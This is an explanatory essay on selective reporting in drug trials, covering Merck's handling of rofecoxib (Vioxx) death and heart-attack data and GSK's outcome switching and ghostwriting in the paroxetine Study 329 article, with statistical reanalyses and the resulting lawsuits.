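Psaty and Kronmal, in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (2008), used documents that became public in a New Jersey lawsuit to compare what Merck calculated internally with what it told the FDA and published. On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician summarised the deaths in the treatment and prevention trials in an internal memo, using an intention-to-treat analysis. In July Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different totals.

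| Trial | Internal count, April 2001: rofecoxib | Placebo | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001: rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment trial | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 |
| Prevention trial | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 |
| Both | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |

The memo gave a hazard ratio of 2.99 (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77), which means that among patients still under observation, those on rofecoxib were dying at about three times the rate of those in the other group. The July counts give a relative risk of about 1.7, with an interval of roughly 0.95 to 3.1. Because that interval includes 1, a reader of the July report could attribute the difference to chance.

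The internal count included people in the prevention trial who died well after stopping treatment. The July report counted deaths in that trial only up to 14 days after treatment ended. That rule probably explains why the rofecoxib count fell from 21 to 15 while the placebo count stayed at nine.

Psaty and Kronmal describe the July figures as on-treatment, but their table shows that Merck's count for the treatment trial also included deaths in the three months after the main one-year study, when some patients switched treatment. Including those months raised the placebo count from three to eight and the rofecoxib count only from 13 to 14. Merck used the narrower on-treatment count in the other trial, and both choices made rofecoxib look safer.

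Using either method consistently would have made the drug look worse. Merck later published on-treatment counts for the treatment trial, with 9 deaths on rofecoxib and 2 on placebo. Adding the prevention trial's 15 and 9 gives 24 and 11, a relative risk of about 2.2 (1.1 to 4.5). The wider count in both trials gives 35 and 17, a relative risk of about 2.1 (1.2 to 3.7). These calculations are rough, but both intervals are above 1. The documents that Psaty and Kronmal describe don't explain why Merck combined the two methods, and the July report didn't clearly describe how Merck had calculated the numbers.

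### When an on-treatment analysis is legitimate

An on-treatment analysis can be better if a drug does harm only while people are taking it. Suppose a painkiller doubles the risk of stomach bleeding, but the risk returns to normal within days of the last pill. During treatment there are 20 bleeds on the drug and 10 on placebo, a relative risk of 2. If the researchers then follow everyone for several more years, each group might have another 30 bleeds. Counting them all gives 50 against 40, a relative risk of 1.25, which makes the harm harder to detect.

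An on-treatment analysis fails if the drug's damage outlasts the treatment, or if the drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it before the worst happens. In 2001, nobody could rule out either problem with rofecoxib. Psaty and Kronmal recommend following every patient to the end of the trial and always running an intention-to-treat analysis of safety, even if the protocol specifies an on-treatment one. Merck's own safety analysis plan for the Alzheimer's trials was based on intention to treat.

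Merck's 2005 briefing for the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, raised a reasonable objection to relying on deaths after treatment. In the prevention trial, Merck had follow-up after treatment for fewer than half the patients. It followed 356 people from the rofecoxib group for a median of 29 weeks and 307 from the placebo group for a median of 20 weeks. The rofecoxib group therefore had roughly 1.7 times as much observation, so more deaths would be expected there even if the drug were harmless. The trial eventually recorded 17 deaths after rofecoxib and five after placebo, a ratio of 3.4, which falls to about 2 after allowing for the extra observation. The hazard ratio in the April memo already allowed for differences in the length of follow-up, but not for differences in which patients Merck managed to follow.

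### What Merck told the FDA about the deaths

The FDA noticed the excess deaths even in the data it had. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the bodies overseeing the trials knew about the deaths, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing the prevention trial. Merck replied that the excess reflected "small numeric differences" that were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites, because it did not believe it had found a safety problem. The prevention trial also had no data safety monitoring board, the kind of independent committee that had monitored VIGOR's results.

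Merck's own calculations contradicted that reply. In slides for an internal meeting on 6 November, a month before the FDA's letter, Merck combined the data from all three Alzheimer's trials. The relative risk of death was 2.56 by intention to treat (*P* = .001) and 2.43 on treatment (*P* = .015). If the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would produce an intention-to-treat difference at least this large about once in a thousand sets of trials.

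Merck had a stronger argument about the causes of death. In its 2005 briefing, it conceded that mortality was significantly higher on rofecoxib, with 36 on-treatment deaths against 19 on placebo in the final data, but said the deaths had a range of causes with no specific pattern. If rofecoxib were killing people by causing clots, one would expect it to cause more non-fatal clots as well, but independent committees confirmed heart attacks, strokes or other clots in 42 patients on rofecoxib and 48 on placebo.

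Kronmal's later analysis, which included deaths after treatment ended, found a clearer pattern. There were 21 deaths from heart disease on rofecoxib and six on placebo, while cancer deaths were nearly equal, at 12 and 11. The evidence on the mechanism was therefore mixed. But an ethics committee would want to know that one group was dying faster even if nobody could explain why, particularly when the drug wasn't helping the patients' memory.

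The prevention trial continued for about two more years. In 2002 the participants agreed to extend it, but their ethics committees had not seen the April analysis. Another 20 people in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group died. Psaty and Kronmal believe a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. They are judging with hindsight, and the difference of eight deaths could be partly chance, but a board would at least have seen the data.

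Merck called the criticism false, misleading or lacking in context. Peter Kim, the head of its research laboratories, told American Medical News (*Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports*, 2008) that the FDA had received complete mortality data from the Alzheimer's research. This is compatible with Psaty and Kronmal's account that Merck submitted the intention-to-treat data in 2003 without detailed analysis or comment. The remaining dispute is over the two-year delay and whether handing over data is enough when the company already has an alarming analysis of them.

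Plaintiffs' lawyers paid Kronmal as an expert witness from 2005 to 2007. Psaty had no part in the litigation but had testified about Vioxx at a Senate hearing. Merck's statistician calculated the hazard ratio of 2.99, so neither man's judgement affects it. The breakdown by cause of death relies on Kronmal's work, although he used Merck's data files and the causes given in its reports.

*Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies* (Avorn, Sigelman and colleagues, 2012) found the same problem with heart attacks and strokes. David Madigan, a statistician at Columbia University, was a co-author. BMJ's *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (2011) summarises an earlier analysis he worked on, which looked at the prevention trial after patients had stopped their pills. It found 22 cardiovascular events caused by clots in the rofecoxib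 group and six in the placebo group (*P* = .02). If the risk persisted after treatment, a 14-day window would have missed some of it. Madigan was also a paid consultant in litigation against Merck, according to mathbabe's *How Big Pharma Cooks Data* (2012), a report on a lecture he gave. In the lecture, he called Vioxx "a line of work where they went astray" and credited the company with much good elsewhere.

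### Who wrote the articles

Journal articles on the two Alzheimer's trials did not appear until 2004 and 2005. Both gave numbers of deaths but no statistical tests, and both concluded that patients had generally tolerated rofecoxib well. The article on the treatment trial described its 11 deaths, nine of them on rofecoxib, as "non-drug related". The article on the prevention trial gave deaths during and after treatment separately, so readers had to add them up to get the important totals, which were 41 in the rofecoxib group and 20 in the placebo group. This is a milder kind of selective reporting than leaving deaths out.

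Merck employed eight of the prevention article's 11 authors. A companion study in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, led by Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine, used court documents to examine who had actually written Merck's papers on rofecoxib. American Medical News reports accusations that Merck recruited prominent academics as lead authors on papers about trials in which they had done little of the work, a practice called *guest authorship*, and that it hired outside writers without disclosing them.

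Merck replied that the outside authors had been closely involved. Steven Ferris of New York University, named as a guest author in one of the study's illustrations, said he had played a substantial part in preparing the manuscript. He thought the criticism might be valid in general but that the researchers had picked the wrong example. Internal drafts can show when a company added an academic's name, but they are weaker evidence of how much that person contributed afterwards. JAMA disclosed that several of the study's authors had worked for the plaintiffs.

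ADVANTAGE is a clearer case because its lead author, Jeffrey Lisse, described Merck's role in it. The trial compared 25 mg of rofecoxib with naproxen for 12 weeks in more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis. Its official purpose was to test how well their stomachs tolerated the two drugs. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on industry ghostwriting, quotes Lisse as saying that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial". Merck also wrote the first draft of the paper, published in 2003, and sent it to Lisse to edit.

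The article left out the deaths of some participants, including a woman whose death Merck's staff had argued about. When a reporter asked Lisse about her, he said he had used the cardiovascular data he was given. Merck's 2005 briefing lists five deaths on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, so the omissions don't establish that the trial found a difference in deaths between the two drugs.

Researchers, some of whom were consultants to the plaintiffs, later read Merck's internal documents and concluded that its marketing department had designed ADVANTAGE as a *seeding trial*. Such a trial recruits many ordinary doctors as investigators so that they get used to prescribing a new drug. A seeding trial can produce valid data, but patients accept the risks of a trial on the understanding that it will answer a medical question. ADVANTAGE also lasted 12 weeks, which was a short time to look for rare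 harms.

### When the pooled trials began to show a risk

Each trial recorded few heart attacks, so researchers later combined the trials to find out when the danger became visible. In November 2004, weeks after the withdrawal, a team led from the University of Berne published a *cumulative meta-analysis* in the Lancet. This method adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the risk each time. The analysis covered 18 Merck trials of Vioxx for arthritis and back pain, with 25,273 patients. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded it, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

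By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). Later results hardly changed this estimate. The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

Most of the early signal came from VIGOR. Just before VIGOR entered the calculation there had been only 16 heart attacks and no sign of a difference (*P* = .86). Its 24 heart attacks brought the *P* value down to .07, and the next trial took it below .05. The analysis therefore could not avoid the question about naproxen. When the researchers separated the trials by comparison treatment, they got these results:

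| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| Painkillers other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |

Merck could point to the first row and say that rofecoxib was no worse than a placebo. The Berne team replied that the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance (*P* = .41). Both arguments are weak because there were too few heart attacks to distinguish the three estimates. The team had better evidence from the observational studies of naproxen. The studies that Merck funded found a larger protective effect than the others, and funding explained much of the disagreement between the studies.

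The way the trials recorded heart attacks also mattered. In trials where an outside committee reviewed possible heart problems, the relative risk of a heart attack with Vioxx was 3.88, compared with 0.79 in the others. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap (*P* = .011). Careless recording can hide a real difference in risk, but VIGOR was among the reviewed trials and accounts for much of the higher figure.

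A second analysis avoided the comparison with naproxen by using only placebo-controlled trials. Through the litigation, Ross, Madigan and colleagues (2009) obtained patient-level data from 30 trials with 20,152 participants. They counted deaths from any cause together with cardiovascular events caused by clots, using the trial doctors' reports.

| Data available by | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | *P* |
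|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | .07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | .05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | .02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | < .001 |

Outsiders could not have done this calculation at the time. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through the lawsuits. Those six trials included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal. But Merck had run all the trials and could have pooled them.

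Merck had pooled its own trials and reached a different answer. Medical Xpress (2009) recounts that its chief executive told a Senate committee in November 2004 that, until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between rofecoxib and placebo. In Merck's final pooled analysis before APPROVe, from 2003, the relative risk of heart attack, stroke or vascular death was 1.14 against placebo (0.77 to 1.68). That interval is compatible with both no effect and a two-thirds increase in risk, so Merck could have said that it had not demonstrated a risk, but not that it had ruled one out.

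The two analyses counted different outcomes. Merck chose its combined outcome in advance and left out most deaths from other causes. Ross and colleagues included all deaths, which avoids disputes over the cause of death but brings in the excess deaths from the Alzheimer's trials, the source of most of Merck's placebo-controlled data. Merck said Ross and colleagues' methods were flawed. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been* discloses that plaintiffs had paid all six authors as consultants, so readers who distrust a sponsor's choice of outcome have the same reason to examine theirs.

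### What hindsight and repeated testing do to the dates

It is easier to identify when a warning appeared once you know which drug was dangerous and what harm it did. In 2001 regulators were watching many drugs, most of which would turn out not to cause heart attacks. When a drug has no effect, a test at the usual threshold of *P* = .05 gives a false positive one time in 20, and repeating the test as new data arrive raises the probability of getting at least one. With four evenly spaced looks, that probability is about 13%. Half of those false positives would suggest a benefit, so among 100 harmless drugs, about six would at some point look significantly harmful.

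The June 2001 result, with a *P* value of exactly .05, is therefore weaker than it looks. The estimate also fell from 2.18 to 1.35 in six months, which is common when an early figure is based on few events. By September 2004 the evidence was strong even after any reasonable correction for repeated analyses, but it included APPROVe, so we can't use it to judge what Merck should have done in 2001.

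The argument that the risk was clear only in hindsight is weaker for rofecoxib than it would be for most drugs. Researchers had predicted the risk in the 1990s from the drug's effect on prostacyclin, and VIGOR had then found more heart attacks, so nobody had to search through hundreds of possible side effects to find this one. Rofecoxib also relieved pain no better than older drugs, and most patients had alternatives. The data available in mid-2001 probably didn't prove that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but a regulator doesn't need proof before ordering a study, and the data were more than enough to justify a large trial designed to find out.

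Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004), in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, similarly criticize the regulators for accepting the naproxen explanation without setting up a way to test it. Merck developed a protocol for a study of cardiovascular outcomes in 2002, but a trial with a different purpose produced the answer first.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck began the Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx trial, or APPROVe, in 2000 to test whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths that sometimes become cancerous. It randomised 2,586 people who had had such growths to 25 mg of rofecoxib or placebo for three years. Unlike the Alzheimer's prevention trial, APPROVe had an outside safety board.

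On 30 September 2004 Merck ended the trial about two months early, as the safety board and the steering committee had recommended, and withdrew Vioxx worldwide. Langton and colleagues write that three weeks earlier Merck had faxed Australian doctors a letter reassuring them that the drug was safe for the heart.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had confirmed heart attacks, strokes or other clots, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). Ten patients died in each group. Merck paid for the trial and employed five of the 12 authors, so a company-run trial with outside monitoring exposed the harm of the company's own drug.

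The article also stated that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months:

| Period | Rofecoxib events | Placebo events | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 | 20 | 1.18 | 0.64 to 2.15 |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 | 6 | 4.45 | 1.77 to 13.32 |

This claim mattered because it implied that Vioxx had not harmed anyone who took it for less than 18 months. But the researchers chose the 18-month dividing point after seeing the data. The confidence interval for the first 18 months also included a doubling of the risk. The much higher ratio after that came mostly from a fall in events among patients on placebo, from 20 to 6, while events among patients on Vioxx barely changed.

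The counting window may also have contributed. Like the July 2001 report on the Alzheimer's trials, the main analysis excluded events that occurred more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. More patients stopped taking rofecoxib than placebo (32% against 25%), and 25 patients on rofecoxib stopped because of high blood pressure, compared with seven on placebo. High blood pressure causes heart attacks and strokes, so the analysis left out later events in some of the patients most likely to have them.

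The journal later published a correction withdrawing the 18-month claim because the formal test of whether the risk changed over time did not support it, according to BTW Media. Researchers followed 84% of the participants for cardiovascular problems after treatment, according to the trial's final report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). There were 59 heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) that didn't change substantially over time. The data were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted a year after the last pill. In MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, the researchers caution that the numbers were too small to establish when the risk began or ended.

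### How many people Vioxx harmed

Every estimate of how many people had a heart attack or stroke because of Vioxx is an extrapolation from a study to the population. No one could count these cases directly, because heart attacks are common in older people and one caused by the drug looks the same as any other.

The simplest estimates of the number of extra heart attacks and strokes start from APPROVe, where 3.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 1.9% on placebo had one of these events. That is a difference of 16 per 1,000 patients over a period of up to three years. Langton and colleagues applied that rate to Australia, where an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 people were taking the drug, and arrived at several thousand extra events. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a worldwide figure of potentially 1.3 million, which is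 what the same rate gives for 80 million users.

The worldwide figure assumes that all 80 million users took the drug for about as long as the patients in APPROVe, but many must have taken it for only a few weeks after an injury or operation. APPROVe found 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years, counting all confirmed clots. If the average user took rofecoxib for six months and the risk was constant, the total would be closer to 290,000. The estimate of 16 extra events is also uncertain because of chance, with an interval from 3 to 28.

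Other assumptions raise the total. The trials mostly excluded people with serious heart disease, but doctors in ordinary practice prescribed the drug to such patients. Among rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% had a history of cardiovascular disease, and heart attacks were eight times as common as in the arthritis trials. The Berne team calculated that there would be one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, compared with one for every 70 patients like those in Tennessee.

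Estimates of deaths in the United States differ even more. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by the FDA's David Graham and colleagues of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, including 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the toll at about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. The two estimates are fairly close on the number of events, but at least a third are fatal in the first and a tenth in the second. APPROVe had ten deaths in each group, too few to settle the question. The evidence reasonably supports an estimate of tens of thousands of extra heart attacks in the United States, but any exact number of deaths depends mostly on the assumptions behind it.

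### What the lawsuits decided

Tens of thousands of people who had taken Vioxx made claims against Merck. The company at first fought the cases one at a time and won most of those that reached a jury. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault.

Jury verdicts in the Vioxx cases against Merck are weak evidence of whether the drug was dangerous, because each jury had to decide whether it had caused one particular person's heart attack. If a drug multiplies the risk by 1.92, as in APPROVe, about 48% of the heart attacks among its users would not have happened without it (1 − 1/1.92). For an average patient, that is just short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in an American civil case. A drug can therefore injure many people even though few of them can prove that it injured them.

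In 2011 Merck also agreed to pay $950 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations of how it had marketed Vioxx. As part of the agreement, it pleaded guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before that use was approved. The civil part covered allegations that Merck had made misleading statements about how safe the drug was for the heart, but Merck did not admit to them.

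## How Study 329 was published as a positive trial of paroxetine

The documents from the Vioxx lawsuits mostly concern a harm that Merck had not set out to measure, while documents from another set of lawsuits concern the more basic question of whether a drug worked. Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The sponsor named two main outcomes in advance, and paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either, but the journal article still concluded that the drug was effective.

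SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sponsored Study 329. It sold paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain.

### What the trial tested and found

Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and several colleagues proposed the trial to the company in 1992. Between 1994 and 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 whose major depression had lasted at least eight weeks. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 took a placebo, and all had a weekly session of supportive psychotherapy.

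The protocol specified two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a depression score that runs from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in the score. The other was the share of patients who *responded*, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (*P* = 0.20), so chance could easily explain the differences.

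The protocol had set 4 points as a difference large enough to matter to patients, and paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points. The confidence intervals for the two groups imply that the true difference was probably between 0.7 points in favour of placebo and 3.9 points in favour of paroxetine. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out the 4-point benefit it was designed to detect, but not a smaller one.

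### Four outcomes out, four outcomes in

The article appeared in July 2001 in the Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (JAACAP), with Keller as the first of 22 authors. It called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) used company documents released in a lawsuit to compare the article's outcomes with those in the protocol. The *P* values here compare paroxetine with placebo only, so the first differs from the three-group figure of 0.20.

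| Outcome | In the protocol | In the article | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in Hamilton score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression scale from a diagnostic interview | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Doctor's rating of improvement, average | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Independence in daily life | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
| Effect of illness on daily life | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
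| Relapse in the six-month continuation | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
| Hamilton score of 8 or below | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| Depressed mood, one item of the Hamilton scale | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| Depressed mood, one item of the interview | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Doctor's rating of "much" or "very much" improved | No | Yes | 0.02 |

Only the four outcomes missing from the protocol were reported as significant. They replaced four planned outcomes that had shown no benefit.

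The company's study report said the new outcomes came from an analysis plan drawn up about two months before staff learned which patients had taken which drug. That timing would be a reasonable defence, because nobody could yet have known which outcomes would favour paroxetine. But Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan and never received it.

The surviving documents support the company's account only in part. Papers from April 1997, six months before the company broke the blind, mention two of the four as possible outcomes: a final Hamilton score of 8 or below, and a doctor's rating of much improved. The mood item from the interview first appears in a known document at least eight months after the blind was broken. Jureidini and colleagues are inconsistent about when the company added the fourth, the Hamilton mood item. James McCafferty, a company scientist and one of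 the article's authors, testified that the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

### How a failed primary outcome came to look positive

The article also blurred the distinction between response and remission, two outcomes with similar definitions. A patient whose Hamilton score fell from 19 to 9 had responded, because the score had fallen by more than half, but was not in remission, which required a score of 8 or below. Paroxetine beat placebo on remission but not on response, which was the primary outcome.

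In the results section, the authors falsely wrote that paroxetine had beaten placebo on "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)". They then gave the remission figures without using the word "remission", so most readers would have mistaken them for the response figures.

The drafts show how this happened. The first described all eight outcomes as primary. Rosemary Oakes, a company statistician and co-author, objected that this was misleading, but the only change was to call them "depression-related" instead. A reviewer for JAMA pointed out that the definitions of response and remission overlapped, and the journal rejected the paper in October 1999. The next version dropped remission from the outcomes listed in the methods section but kept its results. A reviewer for JAACAP then asked the authors to identify the primary outcomes. They identified the two primary outcomes but still did not say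 that paroxetine had failed on both.

The article's main results table reported all eight outcomes correctly, and defenders have argued that readers could therefore judge for themselves, but few seem to have done so. A 2007 review still wrongly credited the trial with a significant result on one of its two primary outcomes.

Outsiders could have found these problems without the patients' records. Le Noury and colleagues found "no discrepancies" between their efficacy analyses and those in the company's study report. The company had analysed the planned outcomes correctly, and the false impression came from the choice of which results to emphasise and how to describe them. Anyone with the protocol could have caught the switch by comparing it with the published table.

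### What 28 measures produce by chance

To guard against chance findings, the protocol required analysts to first run an overall test of whether the three groups differed at all, and to compare paroxetine directly with placebo only if that test was significant. Both the study report and the article gave the direct comparisons but omitted the overall test. When Le Noury and colleagues ran it on the planned outcomes, they found no significant difference among the groups on any of them. They acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is always necessary, but the company had written it into the protocol.

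The safeguard mattered because the study report compared the groups on 28 measures. If paroxetine had no effect on any of them, we would still expect 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false positives at the usual 5% threshold. If the measures were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. Half of the false positives would favour placebo, so the chance of at least one in paroxetine's favour would be 1 − 0.975²⁸, or about 51%. A company that can choose its outcomes afterwards can therefore expect to find a positive result for an ineffective drug about half the time.

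A useless drug would produce four or more favourable results in only about one trial in 200 if the 28 measures were independent. They were far from independent, because many were different ways of measuring whether the same patients were still depressed. If the paroxetine group happened to include more patients who were about to recover anyway, it would do better on the mood items, the remission rate and the doctor's rating together. Correlation leaves the average at 1.4 false positives per trial but makes them cluster, so more trials have none and more have several. The four positive results in Study 329 are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

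The Hamilton mood item is the hardest to dismiss. The simplest correction for testing 28 measures is to divide the 5% threshold by 28, which requires a *P* value below about 0.0018. The article's value of 0.001 meets that threshold, but a company summary quoted in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026) gives 0.003, which is too high. Le Noury and colleagues, who include Healy, say that none of the four results stands up to scrutiny. A small real effect on mood would also fit the data, but confirming it would take a new trial.

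The company already had another trial of paroxetine in adolescents, Study 377, which finished in 1998 and found no benefit on its primary outcomes. A third trial, Study 701, also failed. According to *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025), filed in a lawsuit over the article, GSK knew the result of Study 701 about six months before the article appeared.

### The 1998 memo

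In October 1998 a medical affairs team at SmithKline Beecham wrote a position paper on the first two trials, aiming to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact" of the results. The team considered it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trials had not demonstrated efficacy, because this would harm paroxetine's reputation. It planned to present the positive data from Study 329 at a conference in Paris the next month and then publish a full article.

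After the memo leaked in 2004, a GSK spokeswoman said it drew an inappropriate conclusion and was inconsistent with the facts. The memo is still strong evidence of what some staff wanted, because they wrote it for colleagues before any lawsuit. It doesn't show that everyone who worked on the article had read it. Murgatroyd's complaint quotes an email that Keller sent to GSK in February 2004, after first learning of the memo. Keller asked why the authors had called the study positive in 2001 if the company had considered it negative in 1998.

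### Who wrote the article

The company hired Scientific Therapeutics Information, a medical communications firm, to turn the study report into an article. *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) reports that the firm offered to do the writing, editing and library research for $17,250. Under the contract, only the sponsor would review the first draft, and the full list of authors would not see the paper until the fourth draft. In practice, some authors suggested changes earlier.

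Witnesses disagreed under oath about who wrote the first draft. Neal Ryan, the second author, said Keller had. Keller said that the draft came from his ideas and that the firm's writer, Sally Laden, had typed it up after discussing them with him. Laden testified that she had written it alone and had not spoken to Keller until afterwards. McCafferty and the third author, Michael Strober, supported her account, and the draft's title page names her as the person who prepared it. The published article credits her with "editorial assistance".

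Laden's version is the most convincing, because the title page and two of the other authors support it. The authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten, and some did work on it. Keller and a few colleagues had conceived the trial, and the first three authors made many small revisions. But McHenry and Jureidini found no recognisable contribution to the text from at least ten of the 22 authors.

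Laden had worked from a company synopsis because the full study report ran to more than 1,400 pages. The report named two primary outcomes, but her first draft named eight. When asked why, she said it might have been her interpretation of the data, and later said she did not know. She denied that the company had asked her to make the results look better. McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who was responsible. They see this as a danger of ghostwriting in itself, because unless someone takes responsibility for the whole text, nobody has to explain a false statement in it.

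A law firm that was suing GSK had paid both McHenry and Jureidini to analyse the documents, though not to write their article. For that reason, their judgements about motive deserve some caution. But the drafts and the contract are public, so others can check the factual claims.

### How the company used the article

A public relations firm working for the company was planning a media campaign around the trial until its staff saw the results. "Essentially the study did not really show Paxil was effective," one of them wrote in 2001, adding that this was not something they wanted to publicise.

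In August 2001 a Paxil manager sent the Study 329 article to sales representatives with a memo claiming that the drug showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescent depression. The FDA had never approved paroxetine for anyone under 18. American doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but manufacturers may not promote them for those uses. The company also attached copies of the article to letters answering doctors' questions about treating children.

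*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) cites an estimate from the New York attorney general that American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. Nobody knows how many of those were due to the article, since doctors were already prescribing similar drugs to young people. An FDA officer who reviewed Study 329 in 2002 called it "a failed trial".

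The article also misled other researchers. McHenry and Jureidini found 153 later papers in English that discussed the trial's efficacy results. Only 31 of these reported the results accurately, while 68 repeated false claims that paroxetine had worked and 54 were likely to leave readers with too favourable an impression.

### The authors' and the company's defence

In 2003 Keller and colleagues replied to critics in JAACAP. According to Jureidini and colleagues' summary of the reply, Keller's group believed that paroxetine worked and that choosing the Hamilton scale to measure depression had been a mistake. They may have been right about the scale, since more recent trials in adolescents have often used one designed for children. Psychiatrists who had seen patients improve might sincerely have looked for measures that showed the improvement. But good faith does not explain why the article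 reported success on a primary outcome that had failed.

Some of the authors described the results more cautiously under oath than in print. According to Murgatroyd's complaint, Ryan testified that the trial had shown a "signal" of efficacy but had not conclusively proved that the drug worked, and Strober called the results "suggestive". Either description would have been defensible in the paper's abstract.

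GSK told a congressional committee in 2004 that its three trials together had not provided enough evidence that Paxil was better than placebo, although the first had shown some signs of a benefit. The company continued to defend the article, writing to the researchers planning the reanalysis that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denying that it was false, fraudulent or misleading.

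The company summary that Healy found on GSK's French website in July 2026 describes the trial's results more openly than the article does. It states that the benefit on the primary outcomes was modest and not statistically significant, and that support for the drug comes mainly from secondary measures. The passage Healy quotes does not mention that the four significant measures were not in the protocol.

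### The New York lawsuit and the $3 billion settlement

In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, accusing it of concealing information about paroxetine's safety and efficacy in young people. The settlement that year required GSK to post its trial results online. Le Noury and colleagues later used the posted study report for their reanalysis, in which they also found more suicidal events than the article had reported.

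The federal case ended in 2012, when GSK agreed to pay $3 billion. The payment covered far more than Study 329, though critics often describe it as the penalty for that trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* shows that it also resolved claims about the marketing of several other drugs, the safety data for the diabetes drug Avandia, and the prices GSK had reported to Medicaid. The criminal fine and forfeiture for Paxil and another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, came to about $757 million.

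The government alleged that GSK had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading article about the trial, and had not made available the data from the other two trials. GSK pleaded guilty to misbranding Paxil with labelling that was false and misleading about its use in patients under 18. Murgatroyd's *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026) overstates the plea by describing it as a conviction for misrepresenting the trial's findings, but the allegation about the article was part of the criminal case that the plea settled.

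### The journal's response

JAACAP published no warning about the article for 24 years. Its editor, Mina Dulcan, told the BBC in 2007 that she did not regret publishing it, because it had prompted useful discussion. Critics formally asked the journal to retract the article in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. Brown University also declined to support a retraction. The Brown Daily Herald (2013) quotes the university's statement that it had already conducted "a thorough and impartial review" of Keller's involvement.

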